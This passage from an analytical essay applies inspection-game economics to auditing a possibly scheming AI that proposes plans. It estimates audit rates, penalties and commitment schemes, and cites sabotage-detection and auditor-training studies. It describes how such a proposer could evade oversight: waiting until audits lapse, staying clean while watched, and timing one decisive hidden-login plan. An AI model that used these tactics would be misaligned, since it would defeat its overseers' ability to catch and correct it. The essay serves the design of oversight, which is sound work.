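The sabotaged research projects come closest to the work of a schemer, because an expert designed their flaws to escape an audit. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per project and could use AI systems and run experiments. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Claude Fable 5.1, the AI model that identified the most flaws, was more suspicious of the sabotaged one 73 per cent of the time, although it could not run experiments.

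Shenoy and colleagues caution that one researcher's sabotage is not a representative sample. The researcher also knew the honest result before starting the sabotage, which was an unusual advantage. But the rules required sabotage even where it was hard to conceal, and a schemer would have done honest work in those cases.

Planted flaws that are cruder than real ones make d look too high. Litvak discarded his first set of errors because the AI models found them too easily, and he does not know how closely the final set resembles the errors in real papers. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, and almost every system found more of the blatant ones than of the subtle ones. A safer test therefore uses the subtlest flaws that a skilled opponent can devise.

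A measured rate also applies only to the auditor and instructions it was measured with. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the rates of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points on the same prompt. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 12 per cent of the errors in astrophysics papers when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 37 per cent when given detailed instructions. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 did better when told to look for errors than when asked to review a paper. The overseer should measure d again whenever the auditing model or its instructions change.

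With G = 1 and L = 19, deterrence would require about 232 audits a month if the audits matched the human auditors in the sabotage study, who had a detection rate of 51 per cent and a false alarm rate of 31 per cent. When the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging a project, the auditors flagged 82 per cent of the sabotaged projects but also 73 per cent of the honest ones. At those rates, the overseer would need about 395 audits a month, even though each audit would be more likely to catch a bad plan.

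At the higher bar, 20 audits a month deter the proposer only if it loses about 250 times as much from exposure as it gains from success. Even that figure assumes the auditors can tell sabotage from honest work, because no penalty would deter the proposer if they were guessing.

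## Will the overseer keep auditing once bad plans are rare?

The thresholds so far apply to an overseer that keeps to a fixed audit rate. But audits cost money, and if they deter the proposer, the overseer finds no bad plans. After a year without a discovery, the overseer has good reason to move its two experts to other work, and a schemer that expects this can wait until then to propose a bad plan. So whether deterrence lasts depends on what the overseer gains from auditing as well as on what the proposer stands to lose.

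### The equilibrium without commitment

Let c be the cost of an audit and B what the overseer saves by catching a bad plan, which is mainly the harm it avoids. If a share p of approved plans is bad, an audit catches a bad plan with probability pd, so it is worth pdB − c on average. The overseer audits more when this is positive and less when it is negative. Neither side wants to change its behaviour only when

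p = c/(dB) and q = G/(d(G + L)).

The first equation makes the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The second is the threshold given earlier for an audit before execution. The proposer's gain and loss affect only the audit rate, and the overseer's cost and saving affect only the share of bad plans.

Suppose that c = 1 and B = 50, so that catching a bad plan is worth the effort of 50 audits, or 100 working days. If auditors recognise every bad plan they examine, 2 per cent of approved plans, or 20 a month, are bad in equilibrium. The table shows what happens as the proposer's loss from exposure grows. The last column adds the effort spent on audits to the harm from uncaught bad plans, both counted in audits. It assumes that B is the whole harm a bad plan does.

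| Loss (L) | Audits a month | Bad plans a month | Bad plans caught a month | Total cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times G | 100 | 20 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 49 times G | 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 99 times G | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

Raising the loss from 9 to 99 times the gain cuts the audits from 100 to 10 a month but leaves the number of bad plans unchanged. The overseer does 90 fewer audits, but 1.8 more bad plans go undetected, and the harm from them exactly offsets the saving. In every row, the overseer is as badly off as if it had audited all 1,000 plans.

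Bad plans become rarer only if auditing becomes more attractive to the overseer. If an AI auditor halved the cost of an audit without missing more bad plans, the equilibrium share of bad plans would fall from 2 to 1 per cent. If auditors instead recognised only half of the bad plans they audited, the share would rise from 2 to 4 per cent.

In practice the overseer acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. With these numbers, an audit stops being worthwhile once the overseer believes that fewer than 2 per cent of plans are bad. About 150 audits in a row that find no bad plans support that belief with 95 per cent confidence, which takes seven or eight months at 20 audits a month. A patient schemer could behave well for that long and then start submitting bad plans.

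### Do larger penalties leave violations unchanged?

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) drew the same conclusion about crime. Its example is a driver in a hurry who is deciding whether to speed. A higher fine would reduce speeding if the chance of meeting the police, like the chance of rain, didn't depend on how people drive. But when a higher fine makes drivers slow down, the police have less reason to patrol and cut back, until speeding is worth the risk again. The Robinson Crusoe fallacy, as Tsebelis calls it, is treating an opponent who reacts to you as if he were part of nature.

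Tsebelis's result also covers rewards for good behaviour. If the state makes obeying the law more attractive, the police again patrol less and crime stays where it was. Similarly, making honest work easier for an AI lowers the deterrence threshold, but would reduce bad plans only if the overseer kept the audit rate up. Tsebelis suggests that the upper levels of an organisation might still raise rewards and penalties, because that lets them monitor less. To reduce violations, he would change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

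Tsebelis argues that the equilibrium does not require perfectly rational players. He also reaches it when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and when both sides switch to whatever has recently worked better. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), he gets the same result from two more models, one in which neither side is fully informed and one with more than two strategies. His early evidence from actual crime is more limited. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. That finding fits his theory, but it fits equally well with a deterrent effect that the studies were too weak to detect.

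The result also holds only if the penalty does not change the inspector's payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, a tax office that collects the fines gains more from each discovery when fines go up, so it has more reason to inspect. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game with findings mostly from British studies. In that version, harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law.

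Penalising an AI proposer could also hurt the overseer, which would make bad plans more common. If the penalty is to shut down a proposer that the organisation relies on, the overseer bears the cost of replacing it. Suppose that catching a bad plan saves the cost of 50 audits, but replacing the proposer costs as much as 30. The net saving falls to 20 audits, and the equilibrium share of bad plans rises from 2 to 5 per cent. A penalty that costs the overseer little avoids this.

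Laboratory experiments by Heiko Rauhut and by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues support only half of the paradox. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise them, higher punishment led to fewer inspections, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. An overseer who raises the penalty may therefore see fewer bad plans for a while, even without committing to an audit rate. Counting on this would be unwise with a schemer, which may work out the consequences of fewer audits more carefully than people in an experiment do.

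### Two language models trained against each other

The same problem can arise when the auditor is an AI system that learns from rewards, as in Agarwal and colleagues' solver-auditor model.

The solver receives a reward r_A if its answer is aligned or nobody audits it, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds it misaligned. Its extra benefit from a misaligned answer is Ω. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for auditing an aligned one, and pays r_audit for every audit. The only equilibrium is

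share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp),

chance of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

With r_catch = 50, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 0, 98 per cent of answers are aligned, which matches the 2 per cent of bad plans above. If the auditor also loses 5 for auditing an aligned answer, the aligned share falls to 49/55, or 89 per cent, because misaligned answers have to be more common before auditing is worthwhile. Punishing the solver more heavily widens the gap between r_A and r_M, which lowers the chance of an audit but doesn't change the aligned share.

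Models in training may never reach this equilibrium, because they adjust gradually to each other's latest behaviour and can cycle instead of settling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to try to keep the models near the state where the solver is aligned and the auditor rarely has to act.

They tested the idea on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw each program and either wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or abstained. Training ran for 80 rounds. Before each round, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well or that it had seldom tried. It judged the sets by their outcomes, scoring 1 for a correct program the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong program it caught,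 0.1 for an abstention by the solver, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program the auditor missed.

On 200 problems kept out of training, with eight attempts at each, the share of attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 0.619 to 0.286. The share barely changed in three comparison runs, ending at 0.608 with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, 0.598 with a fixed version of the controller's default rewards, and 0.622 when only the solver was trained.

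The run with fixed default rewards comes closest to an overseer who stops auditing. Partway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7 per cent of the time, although about 60 per cent of attempts on the held-out problems were still wrong. The default rewards may explain this, because abstaining on a wrong program carried no penalty, while the auditor lost between 0.15 and 2 points for a test that missed the error, raised a false alarm or did not run. Agarwal and colleagues offer a less simple explanation, that the solver had improved and correct programs had become common, so the auditor had too little incentive to keep checking. That fits the error rate on the held-out problems poorly. It seems an auditor can stop checking long before bad work is rare if abstaining carries no penalty.

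Most of the improvement with changing rewards came from the solver learning to abstain on problems it was likely to get wrong. When forced to answer every held-out problem, the trained solver was wrong on 86 per cent of those it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent overall. The auditor's training mattered less. On the controller's scale, the fully trained solver scored 0.18 with an untrained auditor, while an untrained solver scored 0.09 with the fully trained auditor.

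On 400 new problems from the LiveCodeBench test, the trained solver gave wrong answers to 57 per cent, against 84 per cent for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems. When forced to answer every problem, it failed on 85 per cent, about the same as the original model, so its programming had not improved on this test. It did worse than the original model on the controller's scale.

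Agarwal and colleagues ran each variant only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Wrong programs are also a weak stand-in for bad plans, because a solver that makes mistakes has no aims to hide. The experiment is better evidence about the auditor, which stopped checking without scheming to.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

An overseer may keep auditing voluntarily if it expects stopping to leave it worse off later. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis took up this question in 1990, when they debated whether a game that two players play only once is an adequate model of crime. If L is 9 times G, an overseer who audits just over 100 plans a month deters every bad plan and pays only for the audits. If it stops, it saves about 100 a month until the proposer notices. The two may then fall back into the equilibrium without commitment, where the overseer loses 1,000 a month. That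 is about 900 more than it spent on auditing, so the first month cancels nine months of savings.

The prospect of harm discourages the overseer from cutting audits only if the overseer would see the harm when it happened. If the proposer plants a hidden login and leaves it unused for a year, the overseer gets no warning during that year that deterrence has failed. If the proposer cannot see how many audits take place, the overseer may also hope that the proposer will never notice a cut.

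The overseer can remove the temptation to audit less by committing to an audit rate that it cannot lower later. The mathematician Michael Maschler proposed this solution in 1966 and called it inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes a version in which the inspector announces the probability of an inspection, then decides each time with a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the inspectee can verify. The inspectee learns the odds before choosing what to do.

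At exactly the threshold audit rate, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. If it violated, the inspector could make compliance strictly better for it by announcing a very slightly higher rate. The only stable outcome is therefore that the inspector announces the threshold rate and the inspectee complies.

When L is 49 times G, an overseer without commitment audits 20 plans a month and receives 20 bad ones. Committing to 21 audits a month eliminates the bad plans and cuts its total cost from 1,000 to 21, although it does only one more audit. Under commitment, a larger penalty also helps because it lowers the threshold, so the overseer can audit less without receiving bad plans.

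Tsebelis also considered police who choose their patrols first, and he found the same level of crime as before. He reasoned that police who patrol enough to stop all speeding will then want to patrol less. This holds if the police are free to change their minds, but it doesn't apply to Maschler's inspector, who can't change his.

Commitment deters violations only while inspections remain. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits, so it obeys the law until the inspections run out and then violates at every opportunity. The simplest case has two days and one inspection. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, while the inspectee gains 1 if undetected and loses 1 if detected. Without commitment, the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. With commitment, it is 1/3, because the inspector uses its inspection on the first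 day with probability 1/3, and the inspectee then violates undetected on the second.

An overseer who always audits exactly 20 of 1,000 plans has the same weakness. If the proposer can see which plans the auditors have taken, it knows when they have taken the twentieth. With random selection, about 47 plans remain on average, and none of them will be audited. Von Stengel mentions the remedy of agreeing on an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number. If every plan has its own 2 per cent chance of an audit, the last plan of the month is as likely to be audited as the first. The number of audits then varies, usually between about 12 and 29 a month, so the overseer needs some experts in reserve.

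Commitment can also fail if whoever sets the audit rate has the wrong incentives. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, studied an inspector who moves first and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. Von Stengel's analysis suggests a possible explanation. An inspector who moves first chooses to deter violations only if it prefers compliance at the threshold rate, and an inspector who profits from violations may not.

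Suppose the auditing team sets the audit rate itself, receives a bonus of 20 for each bad plan it catches, and loses 1 for each one it misses. Bad plans are deterred only if the rate is above 10 per cent. At a rate just above that, the team spends 100 a month on 100 audits and finds nothing. If it sets the rate just below 10 per cent, every plan is bad, and the same 100 audits earn 2,000 in bonuses. After subtracting 900 for missed plans and 100 for the audits, the team gains 1,000. It would therefore choose a rate that fails to deter. A bonus can still encourage auditors to look hard, but someone who does not earn it should set the rate.

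### How an overseer can bind itself

A promise to keep auditing does little to deter bad plans if the overseer can quietly break it. The proposer must believe that the audits will continue, and the audits must be hard for the overseer's own managers to stop.

A public random draw can show that the overseer applies the announced rate. At the end of each day, the overseer closes the list of approved plans and publishes a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan. It then waits for a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a state lottery. A formula published in advance converts the number into a selection of plans, and anyone with the list can repeat the calculation. The draw must come after the list closes, because a proposer that already knew the number could work out which plans would escape an audit.

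The draw determines which plans the auditors should examine, but the overseer still has to pay for the work. A ring-fenced budget, which can be spent only on audits, reduces the temptation to skip them. In the equilibrium formula, c is what the overseer saves by not auditing. If the contracts with the two experts reserve their time for audits, cancelling an audit saves almost nothing. If the overseer could recover only a tenth of the cost, the equilibrium share of bad plans would fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent, or two plans a month, even without any further commitment. The budget has to last through more than one annual review, because a manager who sees only clean reports will question the need for the experts.

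A contract could also make skipping an audit more expensive than doing it. If the organisation owed an outside body twice the cost of an audit for each one it missed, it would audit even when it was certain that every plan was honest. The outside body would need access to the records and would have to be willing to collect the payment.

The overseer could also delegate the audits to someone else. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic research, including a study of income tax audits, in which a separately rewarded supervisor restores the commitment to inspect that the principal lacks. The supervisor keeps inspecting because its reward depends on doing so. However, the supervisor and the inspected party may collude.

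A log that outsiders can read makes all of these arrangements easier to check. Each day's entry would hold the fingerprints, the random number, the plans it selected and the auditors' reports. Plans often contain passwords or trade secrets, so the public version might show only the fingerprints, while an inspector bound to secrecy could read the full text. Comparing the selected plans with the reports would reveal any missing audit.

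The audit log would not reveal shallow audits. An overseer who wants to save money can keep the audit rate at 10 per cent but give each auditor two hours instead of two days. If that reduced the detection rate from 50 to 10 per cent, the chance of exposing a bad plan would fall from 5 to 1 per cent, and the log would still show 100 audits a month. The overseer therefore has to commit to the depth of each audit as well as the audit rate. The reports could record the hours spent and the scripts the auditors ran, and outsiders could repeat a few of the audits. Planted bad plans, like those used to measure the detection rate, also help because they give auditors something to find when the proposer is behaving well.

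Agarwal and colleagues outline a similar procedure for training AI systems, though they have not tested it. An AI reviewer that is cheap to run flags a solver model's answers that look wrong, and a more reliable judge examines all of the flagged answers and a random share of the rest. The system makes the random choice after the answer and the flag are final, and hides it from the solver and the reviewer. If the judge finds an error that the reviewer did not flag, both the solver and the reviewer lose reward, so the reviewer cannot do well by flagging nothing. For plans, the critic would be the reviewer and the auditor would be the judge. Agarwal and colleagues add that answers the judge did not examine should not be recorded as verified, which would also stop an overseer from counting 980 unaudited plans as evidence that audits are unnecessary.

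The commitment needs to set a minimum audit rate, so that the overseer can still audit more when it learns something worrying. It also needs to be renewed early. If it ends in December and nobody has extended it, a proposer can do honest work all year and submit its bad plan in January.

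## Can a larger penalty replace more frequent audits?

An overseer who cannot pay for more audits could instead increase the proposer's loss from being caught. A larger loss lowers the deterrence threshold, so fewer audits are enough to deter the proposer, provided that the overseer has committed to an audit rate.

### Rare audits with heavy penalties

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. If they judge a gamble by its expected value, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment deters them. A state that halves the chance and doubles the punishment then has as many offences as before, but spends less on police, judges and juries. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would then be to bring the chance of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment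 to match. He thought this saving might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and America caught relatively few offenders but punished them severely.

The same trade-off applies to audits. If the proposer keeps its gain after exposure, the threshold is s > G/L, so doubling the loss halves the number of audits needed. With audits before execution, the reduction is nearly as large. For G = 1 and a detection rate of one half, a loss of 19 requires 100 audits a month and a loss of 99 requires 20, which the overseer's two experts can manage. With a loss of 999, two audits a month would be enough.

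Das and colleagues similarly prove that raising penalties can only help an auditor who commits to an audit policy in advance. But in their model the auditor collects the penalties and never punishes an honest report, so a heavy penalty has no drawbacks.

### Limits on the penalty

A fine cannot take more than a person owns. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary article *law, public enforcement of*, use this limit to explain why the state imprisons robbers instead of fining them. Robbers often escape detection, so a fine would have to be very large to deter them, and few could pay it. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that when people differ in wealth, the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest, and perhaps lower than most people's wealth.

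A limit on how much the proposer can lose sets a minimum audit rate for deterrence. If the overseer can't make the proposer lose more than 19, it needs 100 audits a month to deter a gain of 1, however severe a penalty it announces.

Heavy penalties can also make auditors reluctant to condemn a plan. Becker noted that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Suppose the overseer raises the loss from 19 to 99 and, in response, the auditors demand so much evidence that their detection rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The overseer then needs 100 audits a month again.

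The auditors' reluctance is reasonable because they sometimes condemn sound plans. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5 per cent. Replacing 110 audits and a loss of 19 with 22 audits and a loss of 99 leaves an honest proposer's expected loss per plan unchanged, but each false alarm does about five times as much damage.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, describe the same difficulty in a market where firms post a deposit and run language models for customers. If a random check shows that a firm secretly ran a cheaper model, the firm loses part of its deposit. In simulations, taking the whole deposit made every cheating strategy unprofitable. Real systems take only part of it so that an honest firm doesn't lose its whole deposit to one false alarm.

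Shang and colleagues show that partial penalties shrink with repetition. If each exposure takes a fifth of what remains of a deposit of 100, the firm loses 20 the first time, 16 the second and 12.8 the third, while its saving from cheating stays the same. A penalty just large enough to deter one offence therefore fails to deter a long series of them. An overseer who withdraws a proposer's permissions a few at a time faces the same problem.

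Applying the heaviest penalty to every bad plan creates a different problem, because it leaves no extra penalty to deter worse plans. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who would lose his hand for taking five dollars and so may as well take 5,000. To keep offenders from choosing the larger crime, the law has to punish it more than the smaller one. Stigler calls this marginal deterrence.

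Suppose the proposer can gain 1 by hiding a login that only reads the payment records, or 5 by hiding one that can change them. It loses 19 if either is exposed. With 400 audits a month and a detection rate of one half, the first plan is worth −3 and the second 0.2, so the proposer submits the more dangerous one. If the overseer reduced the loss for the first plan to 2, that plan would be worth 0.4 and the proposer would switch to it. The overseer would suffer less harm, but it would make worthwhile a plan that the full penalty had deterred. Polinsky and Shavell describe this conflict between steering offenders towards smaller offences and deterring them altogether.

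In this example, adding 17 audits a month removes the conflict. At 417 audits, a loss of 4 deters the first plan and a loss of 19 deters the second. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion for police patrols and tax audits, which can uncover several kinds of offence at once. Because one detection rate covers all of them, the best penalty rises with the harm and reaches its maximum only for the worst offences. An audit of an AI plan can also uncover several kinds of offence, but to deter the proposer, the overseer has to scale the penalty to the proposer's gain, which the overseer can only guess.

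### What can an AI lose?

A fine hurts almost anyone because money is useful for almost any purpose, but a penalty for an AI system causes a loss only if it interferes with something the system wants.

| Penalty | Aims it frustrates | Aims it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked access | Aims that need particular data, tools or permissions, such as copying customer records | Aims already achieved, or within reach by another route |
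| Retraining | Aims that a later version of the proposer would have to pursue | Aims that the proposer achieves before the retraining |
| Shutdown | Aims that require the proposer itself to keep working | Aims that other copies or a successor will pursue |
| Forfeited payment | Aims that the payment could further | Aims that money cannot further, and all aims of a proposer that cannot spend it |

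Retraining threatens a schemer that behaves well in training to keep its aims, because it might change those aims. But retraining could also teach the proposer to hide bad plans better rather than stop proposing them. Forfeiting a payment works as a penalty only if the overseer has already paid the proposer and the proposer has some use for the money.

The effect of a shutdown depends on how many copies of the proposer exist. If an organisation runs fifty copies with the same aims, shutting one down removes only a fiftieth of their capacity to pursue those aims. If each copy's future work towards those aims is worth 19, withdrawing all fifty after a single exposure would raise the loss from 19 to 950. An exposure probability of about 0.1 per cent would then be enough to deter the proposer from pursuing a gain of 1. However, the organisation would lose all fifty copies because of one plan.

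Shutting down a schemer can be worthwhile even if the threat of shutdown deters nothing, because it removes the schemer's opportunities to do harm. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation and give the loss of a driving licence as an example. When a sanction is meant to incapacitate, its best length doesn't depend on the probability of catching the offender.

### How much is continued work worth?

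Becker measures the cost of a prison sentence as the discounted sum of the earnings the prisoner forgoes, plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom. The cost is therefore higher for someone who could earn more outside. The same method gives the loss to a proposer when an audit exposes it and its deployment ends.

Suppose that honest work is worth 1 to the proposer per plan, and that it values each later plan at 0.95 of the one before. After exposure it still gets the 1 for the present plan, but nothing for any later one. It loses

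L = 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19.

This is the loss assumed in the earlier examples. The factor of 0.95 can reflect the chance that the deployment continues, rather than the proposer's impatience. Shang and colleagues interpret a firm's discount factor mainly this way, as the chance that its arrangement with the service survives another round. On that reading, each plan carries a 5 per cent chance that the deployment ends for some other reason, and the proposer expects to write 19 more plans.

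For a proposer that writes 1,000 plans a month, 19 plans are less than a day's work. If it expected to stay for a year and valued each of its 12,000 honest plans at 1, it would lose 12,000 if caught. Twenty audits a month, at a detection rate of one half, would then deter gains of up to about 121. But a schemer may care little for honest work. If it valued each honest plan at only 0.01, it would lose 120, and the same audits would deter gains of up to about 1.2.

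Discounting also means that lengthening a suspension adds less than proportionally to its deterrent effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, a proposer suspended for its next 20 plans loses 12.2, and one suspended for 40 loses 16.6. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that offenders who discount the future heavily are less concerned about the later years of a prison sentence, so doubling the sentence does not let the state halve the chance of conviction without weakening deterrence.

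A proposer that expects to be replaced soon has less to lose. The table keeps the factor of 0.95, a gain of 1 and a detection rate of one half.

| Honest plans still to come | Loss (L) | Exposure probability needed | Audits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed end | 19 | 5% | 100 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 12% | 232 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 27% | 540 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 51% | Not even 1,000 are enough |
| None | 0 | 100% | Not even 1,000 are enough |

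An overseer who announces that a new model will take over on Friday therefore weakens its penalty all week. It could keep the date secret, audit more as the date approaches, or use a penalty that still works after the replacement. Shang and colleagues propose a lasting penalty of this kind for firms that cheat and then leave. A firm that asks for its deposit back can still lose part of it during a waiting period, although the amount at risk shrinks as the period runs out. An overseer that pays its proposer could similarly withhold the last payments until the auditors have finished auditing its last plans. Replacement may also be no loss to a proposer that expects the new model to share its aims.

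In the last row, the proposer has nothing to lose, so a bad plan is worth (1 − s)G, which is positive at any exposure probability below 100 per cent. Even if the overseer audited all 1,000 plans, the proposer would keep half of its gain on average if the auditors missed half of the bad ones.

### Would the overseer carry out the penalty?

The threat of a shutdown is a weaker deterrent when the organisation cannot do without the system. Suppose the proposer plans all of the organisation's server maintenance and nobody else knows how to do it. An auditor finds a hidden login in one plan, and the overseer cancels that plan. Shutting the system down would stop the maintenance, so the managers may prefer to remove the login and issue a warning.

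If the proposer thinks the overseer will carry out the penalty only one time in five, its expected loss from exposure falls from 19 to 3.8. To deter a gain of 1, the overseer then needs 417 audits a month instead of 100. A lighter penalty can work better if it is certain to follow exposure. If the proposer loses 5 from such a penalty, about 334 audits a month are enough.

A counterargument is that exposing a plan made to serve the proposer's own aims shows the overseer that the proposer has such aims, and later plans may be worse. Removing the proposer may then be in the overseer's interest, even if it is inconvenient, so the overseer would need no special commitment to make the threat of removal credible.

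This argument depends on how convincing the audit is. When bad plans are rare, most condemned plans are false alarms, so an overseer that needs the system will find it easy to believe that the login was a mistake. Auditing each condemned plan a second time would therefore also make the penalty more credible.

The overseer can also reduce its dependence on the proposer in advance by keeping a second system ready to take over, preferably one from a different developer, since a copy of the same model might have the same aims. A spare system costs money even if the overseer never uses it, which reduces the saving from fewer audits. Alternatively, the overseer could let an outside body impose the penalty. That body could, for example, issue the proposer's access keys for a month at a time and refuse to renew them after a confirmed exposure, so that the managers could not keep the system running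 by doing nothing.

### Auditing exposed proposers more often

Regulators often have to work with small penalties. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and a firm it does pursue can expect a penalty well below the cost of compliance. Yet firms comply much of the time. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) report that economists, including Greenberg (1984) and Harrington (1988), have tried to explain this with models in which the agency and the firm react to each other's earlier conduct. In these models, the agency moves any firm it catches into a group that it inspects far more often, so the prospect of closer scrutiny adds to the penalty.

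For example, suppose the heaviest penalty available lowers the proposer's payoff by 1, a bad plan raises it by 1, and audits never err. With a single audit rate, the threshold is 50 per cent, so the overseer needs just over 500 audits a month. Suppose the overseer instead sets up two groups. In the ordinary group, it audits 5 per cent of plans and moves a proposer to the watched group when an audit exposes a bad plan. In the watched group, it audits 20 per cent of plans, and each clean audit gives the proposer a one-in-ten chance of returning to the ordinary group. If an audit exposes a bad plan in the watched group, the overseer audits all of that proposer's plans from then on.

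In the ordinary group, bad plans are worthwhile, so the proposer submits them until an audit exposes one, after 20 plans on average. In the watched group, it works honestly because it wants to return to the ordinary group. With a discount factor of 0.95, the prospect of returning is worth about 3.5 to the proposer after a clean audit, and another exposure would remove that prospect. This raises the loss from exposure from 1 to 4.5 and lowers the threshold audit rate from 50 to 18 per cent, so auditing 20 per cent of the watched plans is enough.

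A proposer takes 50 plans on average to return to the ordinary group, so it spends about 20 of every 70 plans there. If many such proposers together write 1,000 plans a month, about 286 of the plans are bad, and the overseer does about 157 audits. If the overseer spread the same number of audits evenly, all 1,000 plans would be bad.

The groups reduce the number of bad plans but cannot eliminate them, because the proposer behaves well in the watched group only so that it can submit bad plans later. To deter bad plans in the ordinary group too, scrutiny has to leave even an honest proposer worse off. Suppose the overseer permanently audits every plan from an exposed proposer, and the delays make each honest plan worth 0.2 less. The proposer then loses 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 by being moved to the watched group, which brings its total loss to 4.8. Auditing 173 plans a month in the ordinary group is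 now enough to deter every bad plan with a gain of 1. But the overseer must be able to carry out this threat, and if one proposer writes all 1,000 plans, auditing all of them would take a hundred experts.

In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) derives a scheme that needs fewer inspections than Harrington's. It moves firms into the watched group at random and releases them only when an inspection finds them compliant. Such schemes may not explain why real firms comply. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

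Shang and colleagues propose raising the audit rate as warning signs accumulate, such as unusual response times or answers that differ from those of other firms, before anyone has exposed a violation. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, a system that combined this rule with delayed withdrawals and heavier penalties for suspect firms cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 per cent. They acknowledge that the audit rule would lose its advantage if a cheaper model matched the original on every signal. It would also lose its advantage against a proposer that makes its bad plans look ordinary.

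None of these schemes can deter a single decisive plan. Suppose one plan would give the proposer lasting control of the payments system, a gain of 100. In the ordinary group of the two-group example, the proposer has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. It loses about 8 if exposed, from the penalty of 1 and the move to the watched group, so the plan is worth about 94.6 on average. If exposure meant a shutdown with a loss of 19, the plan would still be worth about 94. To deter it at this exposure probability, the loss would have to exceed 1,900.

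The proposer can also choose when to submit such a plan. If it keeps a clean record, it stays in the ordinary group and faces the lowest audit rate when its opportunity comes. Until then it has a great deal to lose, so it may behave perfectly even under light audits. Stigler observed that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums, because each further offence adds to the risk of capture. If each bad plan has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, a proposer that submits 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of being exposed at least once, compared with 5 per cent for a proposer that submits only one. Moving proposers into the watched group at random, as Friesen suggests, would not help much if they could see which group they were in and wait for their release. The overseer therefore has to limit what any single plan can achieve, or audit every plan that could bring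 the proposer such a large gain.

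## Does deterrence require a risk-averse schemer?

The thresholds so far assume a risk-neutral proposer, which accepts almost any risk of exposure if the gain is large enough. People are usually more cautious with large sums. Many would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble pays $50 on average. If the proposer is risk-averse in this way, fewer audits may be enough to deter it.

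### The threshold for a risk-averse proposer

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function u, which gives the value an agent places on each level of wealth. For an AI system, wealth can mean money, computing power or anything else that serves its aims. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, so each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which may not have the highest expected wealth.

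Let w be the proposer's wealth if it works honestly. A bad plan leaves it with w + G if nobody exposes the plan and w − L if an audit does. Honest work is better when u(w) is greater than (1 − s)u(w + G) + s·u(w − L), which means that

s > [u(w + G) − u(w)]/[u(w + G) − u(w − L)].

If u is linear, this equals the earlier threshold, G/(G + L). If u is concave, each unit of gain adds less utility than each unit of loss takes away, so the threshold is lower.

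How much lower depends on the shape of the curve. The simplest case is constant absolute risk aversion, with the function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx).

The coefficient k is larger for a more risk-averse agent. However rich the agent becomes, its utility never rises above 1. The wealth w cancels out of the threshold, so the overseer does not need to know what the proposer already has:

s > (1 − e^(−kG))/(e^(kL) − e^(−kG)).

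As the gain grows without limit, this threshold rises only to e^(−kL), while the threshold for a risk-neutral proposer rises to 1. The product kL measures how much the loss matters to the proposer. If kL is 3, the proposer would accept a certain loss of 79 per cent of L to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing all of L. If kL is 0.1, it would accept a certain loss of 51 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent a risk-neutral proposer would accept.

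The table gives the exposure probability needed for deterrence when L is 19.

| Gain (G) | Risk-neutral | kL = 0.1 | kL = 1 | kL = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 21% | 20% | 12% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 84% | 80% | 37% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 37% | 5% |

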